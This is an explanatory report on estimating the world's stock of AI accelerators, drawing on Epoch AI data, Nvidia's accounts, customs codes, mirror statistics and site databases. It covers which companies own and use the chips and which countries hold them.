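If half the market gets a 10% discount, this ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. With a 5% discount, it is about 1.03. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, so a 21% share would give Microsoft very roughly 2.8 million H100e.

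### The check against capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lived assets such as buildings and servers. Hyperscalers publish the total every quarter but don't say how much they spend on AI chips. The total is still a useful check on estimates of Microsoft's and Meta's chips, because both companies rely mainly on Nvidia for AI computing.

Epoch AI multiplies Nvidia's data-centre revenue by each company's estimated share of it and compares the result with the company's capital spending. For both companies, the fraction of capital spending that went to Nvidia grew quickly in 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the following fiscal year was about $194 billion. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, it would have spent about $21 billion on Nvidia hardware, or 30% of its $72 billion of capital spending. That fraction would have stayed flat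 or fallen slightly in a year when AI was presumably driving Meta's spending up. Epoch AI therefore raised its estimate of Meta's share to 13%, which implies $25 billion, or 35% of capital spending.

Epoch AI also sketched a model that works in the other direction, from total capital spending down to purchases from Nvidia. It puts Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue at about 11%, compared with 13% in the main estimate, and Microsoft's at about 18%, compared with 21%. Both methods depend on judgement, and their results differ by about 15%, which is probably a fair indication of how accurately outsiders can estimate these companies' purchases.

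Capital spending is much less informative about Google and Amazon, since both also spend heavily on their own chips. Google's total was about $90 billion in 2025, including $12 billion to $13 billion on TPUs and probably several times that once their servers and buildings are counted. These figures are consistent with Google buying less from Nvidia than Meta did, but also with a wide range of other shares. Amazon spends more than any other hyperscaler, and a large minority of its spending goes on warehouses and other retail infrastructure.

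### CoreWeave, the best-documented owner

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, is a listed company that does little except rent out AI computing. It has published both chip counts and power capacity. At the end of 2023 it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts, and a year later it had 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts. It had therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

290,000,000 watts ÷ 197,000 GPUs = 1,472 watts per GPU

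Nearly all the new GPUs must have been H100s or H200s, because Nvidia sold few Blackwells before the end of 2024. Each of these chips draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the power goes to the server and other computing equipment. Epoch AI gets almost the same figure, 1,454 watts, from the specifications of Nvidia's servers. The match suggests that CoreWeave reports IT power, which excludes cooling.

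In 2025 CoreWeave published its power capacity each quarter but no chip counts. Capacity rose from 360 megawatts to 420, 470, 590 and then 850. Converting these figures into chip counts requires a guess about which chips CoreWeave installed. The 260 megawatts it added in the last quarter could run about 177,000 H100s, or about 125,000 B200s at an estimated 2,080 watts each. The B200s would provide as much computing power as about 310,000 H100s, which is about 75% more than the 177,000 H100s would provide.

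Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers outside China. It also assumes that CoreWeave took one quarter to install them at first, but only about five weeks by the end of the year, when it was installing chips within weeks of getting access to a new data centre. On these assumptions, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 497,000 GPUs installed at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 758,000 to 805,000 H100e. Adding chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but could not yet power raises the estimate to 852,000 H100e.

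Epoch AI checks its count of CoreWeave's running chips against the company's revenue. It assumes that customers paid $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a Blackwell, and that CoreWeave rented out 80% of its capacity. Under these assumptions, the chip count implies revenue of $4.93 billion in 2025, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. This is reassuring, but assuming 90% instead of 80% would have raised the implied revenue to about $5.5 billion. The check could therefore reveal a large error in the chip count, but not one of 10%.

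The range for CoreWeave's running fleet, only 3% on either side, is too narrow. If all of CoreWeave's new chips in 2025 had been B200s, the fleet would have been close to 840,000 H100e, well above the top of the range. A second check by Epoch AI multiplies CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by the computing power per megawatt at a large site in Abilene, Texas. It gives 734,000 H100e, below the bottom of the range. Abilene is a poor comparison, though, because it uses Blackwells while about half of CoreWeave's GPUs are older Hoppers. Epoch AI's own wattages also imply about 1,200 H100e per megawatt for a site full of B200s, but its estimate for Abilene is only 864.

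Even so, CoreWeave's total is unlikely to be wrong by more than about 10%, a much smaller error than for most owners. Other neoclouds are harder to count this way because few publish as much. Nvidia puts the installed capacity of its neocloud partners at about 3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's 850 megawatts would be a little over a quarter of that.

### Oracle and AMD's customers

The only public unit count for Oracle is Omdia's figure of 125,000 chips for 2024, which Epoch AI converts into about 5% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI then estimates the 2025 share from capital spending. Oracle spent about $35 billion in the four quarters through November 2025, roughly half as much as Meta, which would suggest a share of about 6%. But Oracle rents its data centres and says the "vast majority" of its capital spending goes on equipment, so Epoch AI raises the share to 7% or 8%.

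The Abilene site offers a rough test of Oracle's estimated share. A share of 7% to 8% means that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. By September, Abilene had about 250,000 H100e, all of which Oracle reportedly bought. Oracle's largest project could plausibly have taken half of its new chips, but a third or two-thirds would be plausible too.

Headline figures in press reports need checking. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for the Abilene site. That would be $100,000 per chip, about twice the usual per-chip cost of a complete rack, so the $40 billion may include other equipment or a later expansion.

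Estimates of who owns AMD's chips also depend heavily on Omdia. The firm estimated that Meta bought about half of all MI300X chips, AMD's main accelerator in 2024, while Microsoft bought about 30% and Oracle just over 10%. Epoch AI doubts that two buyers took 80% of the market and treats these shares as high-end estimates. It has no newer figures, so it applies the same shares to 2025 but widens the range for Meta to between 30% and 60%. AMD chips make up about a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to Meta, so Omdia's estimate affects Meta's total considerably.

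### The ranking of owners

Google is the largest owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that it owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of these, with a 90% interval of 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Meta has about 2.3 million, with an interval of 1.9 million to 2.8 million. Companies based in China together own just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

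The intervals for Google's and Meta's total holdings do not overlap, but the intervals for their Nvidia chips do. Meta has between 1.42 million and 2.37 million H100e in Nvidia chips, and Google has between 0.95 million and 1.58 million. Both ranges include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales, so the overlap alone does not put Meta's lead in Nvidia chips in doubt.

Google could have more Nvidia chips than Meta only if analysts had badly misjudged how Nvidia's sales were divided among its customers. In 2025, for example, Meta's estimated 13% share would have to be too high and Google's 9% too low, by more than four percentage points combined. These errors could well occur together, since the shares have to add up to Nvidia's total and overestimating one customer's share leaves too little for the others.

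### The Oracle correction and the hyperscalers' share

Bookkeeping errors can distort ownership estimates as much as errors in judgement. On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other", the residual left after subtracting all named owners. The error had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or around 5%, and the residual by a much larger percentage. The correction also made the owners' total match the total in the separate sales dataset again.

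The error, which no interval covered, also affected the most widely quoted result, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI put that share at about two-thirds before the correction. Its corrected estimate was 71% for the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Removing a 5% excess from the total is enough to raise a 67.5% share to 71%.

The 71% is the latest estimate of the hyperscalers' share of all chips sold, and that share may not have risen since. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending in October 2026, of which $60.1 billion (56%) came from Hyperscale customers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Their share was 68% in January on the same revised definition. Revenue from Nvidia's other data-centre customers had almost tripled in a year.

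Google's share will also become harder to estimate, because Anthropic has begun to buy TPUs directly, ordering $21 billion worth in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive has spoken of 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts into roughly 600,000 chips, or 10% to 20% of the year's TPU production. The estimates credit every TPU to Google through 2025, but doing so for 2026 would clearly be wrong.

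### Joint ventures, leases and loans

A single site can involve several companies. At Abilene, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site. OpenAI uses the computing power but, as far as Epoch AI knows, has no ownership stake.

In other cases, investors own part of a project that the estimates credit to a technology company. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's two large campuses, and will own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. Epoch AI still credits the technology company because it wants to know who controls the chips, and it advises against using its figures to value a company's assets. A company may also own a cluster outright but pledge it as security for a loan, so a lender could end up with the chips.

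Arrangements in which an investment vehicle owns the chips are likely to become more common. In August 2026, Nvidia announced partnerships with six financial firms, including Blackstone and KKR, to raise over $500 billion to fund computing for AI developers. A count based on technology companies' accounts could miss chips owned this way.

### Who uses the chips

Most leading AI developers rent their computing power or share a parent company's. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five of them had available for research, training and serving their models. The table uses figures from the estimation models behind the explorer.

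| Developer | End of 2024, median H100e | End of 2025, median H100e | End of 2025, 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

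The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind also overlap, and in this case their order is uncertain. The OpenAI estimate starts from the company's disclosed power capacity and the DeepMind estimate from Google's purchases, so most possible errors in one would not affect the other.

For DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with Google's 5 million H100e and assumes that 69% were running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to outside customers but also runs DeepMind's models for businesses. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest. That makes 46% of the running chips, or about 1.6 million H100e. Epoch AI similarly guesses that Meta's lab gets about half of Meta's computing power and that the systems that choose posts and advertisements get the other half.

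The main source for Anthropic's capacity is a memo from its competitor OpenAI to OpenAI's investors. The memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own 1.9 gigawatts, but Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or that Trainium chips and TPUs cost it less. OpenAI may also have had reasons to exaggerate or play down a rival's size, so Epoch AI widens the interval to allow for bias.

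It is unclear, too, where using chips ends and selling access to a model begins. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on computing power that could be up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's fleet. The OpenAI estimate probably excludes this computing power, but the Anthropic estimate includes similar computing power at Amazon, Google and Microsoft because Anthropic pays for it.

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or roughly 40% of the 15.5 million that were running, assuming chips take one quarter to install. Epoch AI likewise thinks most AI computing power goes to users other than the leading developers, though the leading developers' share is growing.

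Large owners also rent from each other. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e. Google, the world's largest owner, agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX for $920 million a month, starting in October 2026.

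## What do company accounts and customs records show about countries?

Most of the world's accelerators belong to US companies, but those companies have data centres in many countries, so a list of owners is a poor guide to where the chips are. Chip makers' accounts break down revenue by country, and customs offices record the goods that cross their borders. However, both kinds of record can attribute a chip to a country where it spends only a few weeks, and company accounts can attribute it to a country it never enters.

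### Nvidia's revenue by country

A single sale can involve several countries. Suppose a Taiwanese server maker orders accelerators from Nvidia and asks Nvidia to invoice its Singapore office. Nvidia ships the chips to the server maker's factory in Mexico, and the finished servers go to a US cloud company's data centre in Malaysia.

| Way of assigning the sale | Country |
|---|---|
| Billing address | Singapore |
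| Headquarters of Nvidia's direct customer | Taiwan |
| Shipping destination | Mexico |
| Headquarters of the end customer | United States |
| Place where the chips run | Malaysia |

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year to January 2025 divided revenue by billing address. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18% of revenue, or nearly $24 billion, more than those billed in China. But shipments to Singapore accounted for less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing and that the products almost always go elsewhere. An estimate based on billing addresses would therefore place at least nine times as much hardware in Singapore as Nvidia shipped there.

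In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia began assigning revenue to countries by the location of the customer's headquarters. This largely stops sales from being counted under Singapore just because they are invoiced there. Revenue can still be assigned to a middleman's country, because many of Nvidia's direct customers are Taiwanese server makers. Taiwan accounts for about a fifth of revenue on the new basis, but Nvidia attributes 76% of the data-centre portion of that to end customers in the United States and Europe. The remaining 24% is less than 5% of Nvidia's total revenue, and some of that hardware presumably left Taiwan too.

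Even the adjusted figure doesn't show where the servers are. It combines the United States with Europe, and an end customer based in the United States may install the servers in Malaysia. A chart that joined the old figures to the new ones would also be misleading, because the change in definition would make sales to Singapore appear to collapse.

For China, the type of chip has been a better guide to location than the billing address. Nvidia made the H20, H800 and A800 for the Chinese market, so sales of these chips point to China whichever office pays for them. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's Chinese sales from its revenue from these chips and from what the company has disclosed about its revenue in China. This method will work less well if Nvidia sells large numbers of H200s in China, because it sells the same chip elsewhere. It also misses smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates separately.

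### The trade codes

Customs records follow physical goods, so they are closer to what a map needs. Almost all countries classify traded goods using the Harmonized System, an international list in which the first six digits of a product code have the same meaning everywhere. Accelerators can travel under several of these codes:

- **8471.50** covers the processing units of computers, including many servers.
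- **8471.80** covers other computer units, which can include accelerator cards.
- **8473.30** covers computer parts and accessories, such as circuit boards with chips already mounted on them.
- **8542.31** covers processors and controllers shipped as separate chips.

None of these codes isolates AI hardware, since an ordinary office server can share a code with a rack of Nvidia's newest GPUs. The United States used the first three codes for the 25% tariff it imposed on advanced AI chips in January 2026, but had to add technical performance thresholds, according to Consilium Law.

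The customs code for separate chips, 8542.31, is the least useful. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* puts world imports under this code at $304 billion in 2023, 15% less than in 2022, even though quarterly sales of AI computing power grew about sixfold during 2023. Accelerators were too small a part of this trade to outweigh a slump in other chips, and many crossed borders on boards or in servers, under other codes. The leading importers were Hong Kong, China, Singapore and South Korea, which reflects where companies trade chips and build electronics.

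The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* leaves out code 8542.31 and counts the total of the other three codes as AI-related trade. It warns that this total may be too high, because it includes ordinary computers, or too low, because some AI products are traded under other codes. World imports under the three codes came to about $322 billion in the first seven months of 2025.

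Much of that trade had nothing to do with AI. In 2022, when few companies were buying accelerators in bulk, imports under the same codes already averaged $23 billion a month. Subtracting that average as a rough allowance for ordinary computer trade removes half of the 2025 total. The table shows each importer's share before and after this subtraction, calculated from the Federal Reserve's monthly figures.

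| Importer | Share of AI-related imports, January–July 2025 | Share of the increase over the 2022 average |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 52% |
| China and Hong Kong | 25% | 26% |
| European Union | 8% | 6% |
| Mexico | 6% | 7% |
| All others | 20% | 9% |

The subtraction is crude because ordinary computer trade may have grown or shrunk since 2022, and some of the 2022 imports were AI hardware. But it changes the US share by 12 percentage points, which suggests how much ordinary computers can distort a national figure.

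The distortion is smaller for a country that used to import very little. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia were worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025, according to official figures. The researcher Lennart Heim noticed the figures, and Tom's Hardware reported them in *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Because Taiwan exported so little to Malaysia in March 2023, almost all of the 2025 figure must come from something new, and AI servers are the obvious candidate. The figures don't show whether the servers stayed in Malaysia. Tom's Hardware said Malaysia might be building AI data centres but might also be a route for smuggling.

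### Chips inside finished goods

Customs offices classify a product as a whole. A car that crosses a border counts as a car, and the chips inside it don't appear in the figures for chips. Miller (2025), in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, a paper for the American Enterprise Institute, estimates how many chips enter the United States this way:

| US chips, 2024 | US$ billion (approx.) |
|---|---|
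| Consumption (25% of world sales of $627 billion) | 156 |
| Production in the United States | −68 |
| Recorded chip imports | −40 |
| Net imports hidden inside other goods | 48 |

The result, which Miller rounds to $50 billion, depends heavily on the estimated US share of chip consumption. Miller supports this estimate by noting that the United States has about a quarter of the world's economic output and assuming that countries use chips roughly in proportion to output. Hidden imports would be $17 billion if the share were 20% and $80 billion if it were 30%. For AI accelerators, the estimate is much too low, because the US share is far above a quarter.

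Nvidia reported compute revenue of about $102 billion for the year to January 2025. If even half of that hardware went to the United States, it was worth more than all US chip imports recorded for 2024, which include chips of every kind. Most accelerators must therefore have entered the country as part of something else, usually a server or a circuit board.

Recorded chip imports also include many chips made in the United States. Companies such as Intel send these chips to countries such as Malaysia or Costa Rica for packaging, then bring them back. Miller thinks this accounts for much of the $40 billion. A count of accelerators based on chip imports would therefore miss most accelerators and include many other chips that had only been sent abroad for packaging.

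### Assembly and re-exports

Trade data under the server codes include accelerators that the chip code misses, but they can count the same accelerator more than once. For example, a circuit board worth $30,000 might leave Taiwan for a factory in Mexico that builds it into a server. When the finished server enters the United States, the board's share of its value might be $40,000. That one board would add $70,000 to world imports, and a table of import shares would give Mexico 43% of that amount, although the board only passed through.

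In this example, correcting Mexico's figure by subtracting its exports from its imports gives minus $10,000 of AI hardware, because the factory added value to what it imported. A researcher has to estimate that added value, or count chips rather than dollars.

Mexico's AI-related imports rose from about $1 billion in January 2024 to $3.5 billion in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve. Its AI-related exports to the United States almost doubled between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025, and the United States took about four-fifths of what it exported. Much of the AI hardware recorded as arriving in Mexico is therefore probably now in the United States.

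Sources disagree about where Mexico's chips come from. Miller puts the US share of its chip imports at 60%. World Trade Atlas' *The Hardware Behind AI Has Several Centers* (2026) puts it at 9.7% for 2024, with Malaysia the largest source at 22.4%. A likely explanation is that many chips reach Mexico from Malaysia through US warehouses, so one record might list the country where a chip was packaged and another the country that last shipped it. Both figures could be accurate, but a researcher tracing accelerators through Mexico would get very different results from them.

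Hong Kong causes a similar problem on a larger scale. It imported $219 billion of chips in 2024, more than mainland China, and much of that trade then went elsewhere. United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and the mainland separately, so a chip that goes through Hong Kong to Shenzhen counts as an import twice. World Trade Atlas does not correct for re-exports. The trade database it uses also has no separate entry for Taiwan, the country that matters most for accelerators, and includes Taiwan's exports in "Other Asia, nes" ("not elsewhere specified").

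### Mirror statistics

Most international shipments should appear in two sets of records, once as an export and once as an import. The two sets are called mirror statistics. Small differences between them are normal because goods can leave in one month and arrive in the next, and because many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports. A large or lasting difference can be a sign that goods changed destination on the way or were falsely declared.

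The Federal Reserve compares US and Taiwanese records of the same trade. The table shows totals of the Fed's monthly figures for January to July 2025, in billions of dollars.

| Code | US imports from Taiwan, by US records | Taiwan's exports to the US, by Taiwanese records |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| 8471.80 | 8.8 | 32.7 |
| 8473.30 | 23.0 | 9.6 |
| All three | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The US and Taiwanese totals differ by about 3%, but under code 8471.80 Taiwan's figure is almost four times the US one. The two customs services seem to put many of the same products under different codes. A researcher who used only one code could therefore get a badly wrong answer, even though both governments publish detailed data and most of the trade is legal.

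The close match in the totals may be partly luck. For 2024, Taiwan recorded $54.5 billion of exports and the United States $47.6 billion of imports, a gap of about 15%. Freight costs can't explain this gap, since they would make the import figure larger. The 15% gap is probably a better guide than the 3% gap in the totals to how accurately customs data measure AI hardware moving between two cooperative countries.

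The gap between two countries' records of the same trade can be far larger when some traders have a reason to hide shipments. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Mirror statistics work only if at least one side records the goods correctly. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport seized 30 AI servers that the shippers had declared as electric components. The servers were worth about $12.2 million, or $400,000 each, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). They were in transit between two other Asian countries. If the shippers had used the same false description at every border, all three countries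 would have recorded the servers under the wrong customs code, and comparing their records would not have revealed them. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* relies mainly on public indictments and journalism for evidence of chips redirected to China.

### From dollars to H100e

Customs data usually give a value in dollars, so a researcher who wants computing power has to estimate two more numbers:

H100e = import value × share that is AI hardware ÷ price per H100e

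The price depends on which chips are in the shipment, and the trade code doesn't show that. The table uses the prices and conversion rates from earlier sections. The H20 price is Nvidia's H20 revenue divided by Epoch AI's estimate of the number sold.

| Contents of a $1 billion shipment | Price per chip (approx.) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | $13,500 | 11,000 |
| H100 | $30,000 | 33,000 |
| Blackwell, in racks of 72 | $36,000–$49,000 | 51,000–69,000 |

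A billion dollars buys about five or six times as much computing power in Blackwells as in H20s. If all of Taiwan's $1.87 billion of computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 had been H100s, they would have come to about 62,000 H100e. If they had been Blackwell racks, the total would have been between 96,000 and 130,000 H100e. The H100 total would be lower if it included the extra cost of complete servers.

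The same effect helps explain why China's share of computing power is smaller than its share of spending. In March 2025, the month before the United States restricted sales of the H20, China and Hong Kong imported $18.7 billion of AI-related goods, slightly more than the United States did. Any H20s among these imports provided much less computing power per dollar than the hardware going to the United States.

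Counting chips instead of dollars only partly solves this, because chips differ in computing power. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* gives a median estimate of 147,645 A100s sold by Nvidia in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90% interval of about 113,000 to 191,000. Their combined computing power was only 46,554 H100e. The earlier figures for China, 18% of the world's chips but only 10% of its computing power, imply that the average accelerator there is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere.

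Declared values add further errors. The value of a rack includes ordinary processors, cables and cooling equipment. When one branch of a company ships to another, the declared price may not be what an outside buyer would pay.

### Epoch AI's import dataset

Epoch AI released its dataset of AI chip imports on 27 October 2026 and updated it on 12 November. The shares given earlier, 72% of computing power since 2022 for the United States and about 10% for China, come from this dataset. China's share includes chips it makes itself. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the sources as global customs records and data on domestic production.

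Companies package nearly all advanced accelerators in Taiwan, as 何 explains, so most accelerators have to pass through Taiwanese customs before they can reach a data centre anywhere else. The method starts with Taiwan's customs records, which avoids much of the ordinary computer trade recorded under the same codes. China accounted for about 40% of the world's exports of computers and their parts in 2024, according to World Trade Atlas, but few leading accelerators are first shipped from there.

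Taiwan's customs records show only the first country that chips are shipped to. When chips go to a server factory in Mexico, a researcher has to trace the finished servers to the next country. Chips that stay in Taiwan don't appear among its exports. Chinese-made chips used in China never cross a border, so Epoch AI has to add them using production estimates.

The US share has been rising. It was 78% for computing power acquired in the first half of 2026, according to 何. If sales grew at the rate Epoch AI reports, almost 40% of all the computing power sold since 2022 was sold in that half-year. The US share before 2026 must then have been about 68% to give a cumulative share of 72%.

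China's 10% and America's 72% leave 18% for all other countries combined. World sales by the middle of 2026 were very roughly 33 million H100e, so 18% would be about 6 million, more than Google owned worldwide at the end of 2025. The Federal Reserve's figures suggest that the European Union has a substantial part of this, and Taiwan's exports suggest that Malaysia does too. But the dollar value of imports is too rough a measure to divide the 6 million among countries. One large data centre or a few months of re-exports could change the estimate for a small country by a factor of several.

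The US share is much less sensitive to errors. Epoch AI's summary gives it as a single figure, but the mismatch between US and Taiwanese records for 2024 offers a rough test. If the amount of computing power going to the United States were 15% lower than estimated, with other countries unchanged, the US share would fall from 72% to 69%. If it were 15% higher, the share would rise to 75%. The change is small because US chips make up most of the world total, so an error in counting them changes both the US figure and the world total. The share would fall further if chips had been sent on from the United States to other countries, since those countries' totals would rise. Moving a tenth of the US chips elsewhere would reduce the share to 65%.

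China's share is more uncertain relative to its size, partly because some of it comes from production estimates rather than customs records. Replacing Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2025 output with the US Commerce Department's much lower one would reduce China's share from 10% to about 9%, even if the estimates for other years stayed the same. Counting smuggled chips could raise the share if customs records list them as arriving in Malaysia or another country along the route.

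The 10% is also about twice the share that Epoch AI attributed to Chinese companies in its ownership data for the end of 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips.

How a dataset treats Hong Kong could matter as much as any of these errors. The 600,000 H200s that Crawford describes as waiting there amount to almost 2% of the computing power sold worldwide by mid-2026. A dataset that combined Hong Kong with the mainland would count them as China's while they were still in storage, and one that separated the two would count them as Hong Kong's, though they might never run there.

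## How much do databases of named sites cover?

Customs records can show that a server reached Malaysia, but not which building it went into or who runs it there. To build a site database, researchers instead look for data centres one at a time, estimate how much computing power each contains, and add up the results by country, owner or host. They never find every site, and some kinds of site are much easier to find than others.

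### How researchers build a site database

People who compile these databases find possible sites, decide which ones qualify, and write a record for each. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed public account of this process in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They tried to list the AI supercomputers that started operating between 2019 and early 2025, and they define an AI supercomputer as a group of accelerators on a single campus with enough computing power to train large AI models.

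The researchers looked for candidates by running Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "H100 cluster", covering 12 days at a time, and also searched for individual countries. The searches produced over 20,000 web pages, from which a language model extracted names and chip counts. Removing duplicates left about 2,500 possible systems, which the researchers checked by hand. They also used company announcements, lists of AI models and the Top500, a ranking of supercomputers that owners join voluntarily.

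A system qualified if it had at least 1% of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputer when it started operating. This threshold rose as the leading systems grew. It was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 but had reached 2,000 by March 2025, when the leader was xAI's Colossus with 200,000 accelerators. Small hosts fall below the threshold, even if they publicise themselves well.

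Each record gives details such as the chips, owner, location and start date. Sites keep growing, so Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) calls for a new record when a site's performance rises by more than 20% or when the owner replaces most of its chips. The new record is linked to the old one to prevent double counting. The researchers calculated the country shares from only 470 of the database's 825 records. They left out planned systems (113), possible duplicates (92), systems that might be spread over several campuses (36), doubtful reports (15) and another 99 that were mostly too small.

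### The 2025 results

The United States had about 75% of the dataset's computing power in 16-bit arithmetic and China had about 15%, or 20% as much as the United States. The gap is wider in H100e, which use 8-bit speed where a chip supports it. US systems totaled 850,000 H100e and Chinese systems 110,000, or about 13% as much.

Most of the difference arises because the two countries' totals rise by different amounts from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic as at 16-bit, and the US total nearly doubles, but China's rises by only about 15%. Many Chinese systems may use chips without 8-bit support, or their owners may have published only a 16-bit figure. In the second case, the H100e total understates China's computing power.

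Outsiders cannot check individual Chinese entries or match them against their own lists, because the public version hides names and source links and rounds numbers to one significant figure. A system with 1,500 chips, for example, appears as 2,000. Pilz and colleagues also withheld their method for finding Chinese systems because, they said, Chinese web pages cited in earlier public reports had been redacted or replaced with malware. The secrecy may keep their sources available.

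The researchers estimated that the dataset covered 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. A later estimate from Epoch AI supports this range. It found that the world's stock tripled during 2025, to about 20 million H100e, which implies that designers had sold about 6.7 million by the end of 2024. The US, Chinese and European Union systems in the dataset add up to about 1 million H100e, or 15% of the 2024 total.

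Coverage varied greatly between groups. The table shows the share of each group's chips that the dataset included, based on public estimates of chips produced or owned.

| Group | Share recorded |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 20–37% |
| AMD MI300 | 18% |
| Nvidia A100 | 8–16% |
| Google TPUs | under 4% |
| Nvidia H800 and A800, made for China | under 1.5% |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| Microsoft's H100s | 14–25% |
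| Google's H100s | 5% |
| ByteDance's Hopper chips | 3% |
| Apple's H100s | 0% |

Companies that sell chips to many customers like to advertise successful projects, which helps explain why the dataset covers Nvidia and AMD chips well. Google had little reason to publicise systems it used itself. The search terms also named the H100, A100 and V100 (an older Nvidia chip), which may have slightly raised coverage of those chips. Governments are more open than companies, so the private sector's true share was probably higher than the 80% in the dataset.

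Epoch AI took over the dataset, renamed it GPU Clusters, and later retired it. The dataset's page links to a successor that relies much more on satellite images.

### The AI Data Centers database

The successor, now called AI Data Centers, began in November 2025 with 13 of the largest US sites. It counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 kilometres of each other, as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator. A copy of the database's main page from late November 2026 lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 gigawatts.

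Researchers still find many of these sites through news reports, company announcements and social media. One discovery can lead to another. While studying Meta's Prometheus data centre in Ohio, Epoch AI came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then confirmed the find by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. This approach works well near known sites and for companies whose buildings are familiar, but it helps less with an unfamiliar operator in a country where nobody has started looking.

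The database favours large sites, although it includes smaller ones abroad than in the United States. With some exceptions, it includes only data centres that began operating in 2024 or later. Older chips account for little of the missing computing power, because they provide only a small share of the world's total. Older data centres refitted with new chips could account for more.

Epoch AI calculates coverage by comparing the computing power at recorded sites with its own estimate of world sales:

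coverage = H100e running at recorded sites ÷ H100e sold up to about three months earlier

For 31 March 2026, Epoch AI divided the 5.2 million H100 equivalents at recorded sites by the 20.2 million sold through 2025 and got 26%. The three-month gap allows for the time between sale and installation. By 16 September the estimate was 44%, with 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December it was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%.

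The December figure can be roughly reconstructed from the sites' power. The four sites with the most computing power average about 1,080 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, 15.1 gigawatts would support about 16 million H100e, or about 40% of the 40 million that a simple extrapolation gives for sales through September. This checks the arithmetic more than the result, since all the inputs come from Epoch AI.

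Much of the rise since March came from sites already in the database. OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas went from about 250,000 H100e to 1.02 million, and xAI's Colossus 2 from 280,000 to 1.11 million.

### Why the interval is so wide

The top of the December interval is 2.6 times the bottom, which errors at individual sites can't easily explain. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of one site's IT power has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors at 96 sites were unrelated, most would cancel out, and their total would probably be within 10% of the truth. This width therefore has to come mainly from errors that affect many sites in the same direction, or from errors in the world total.

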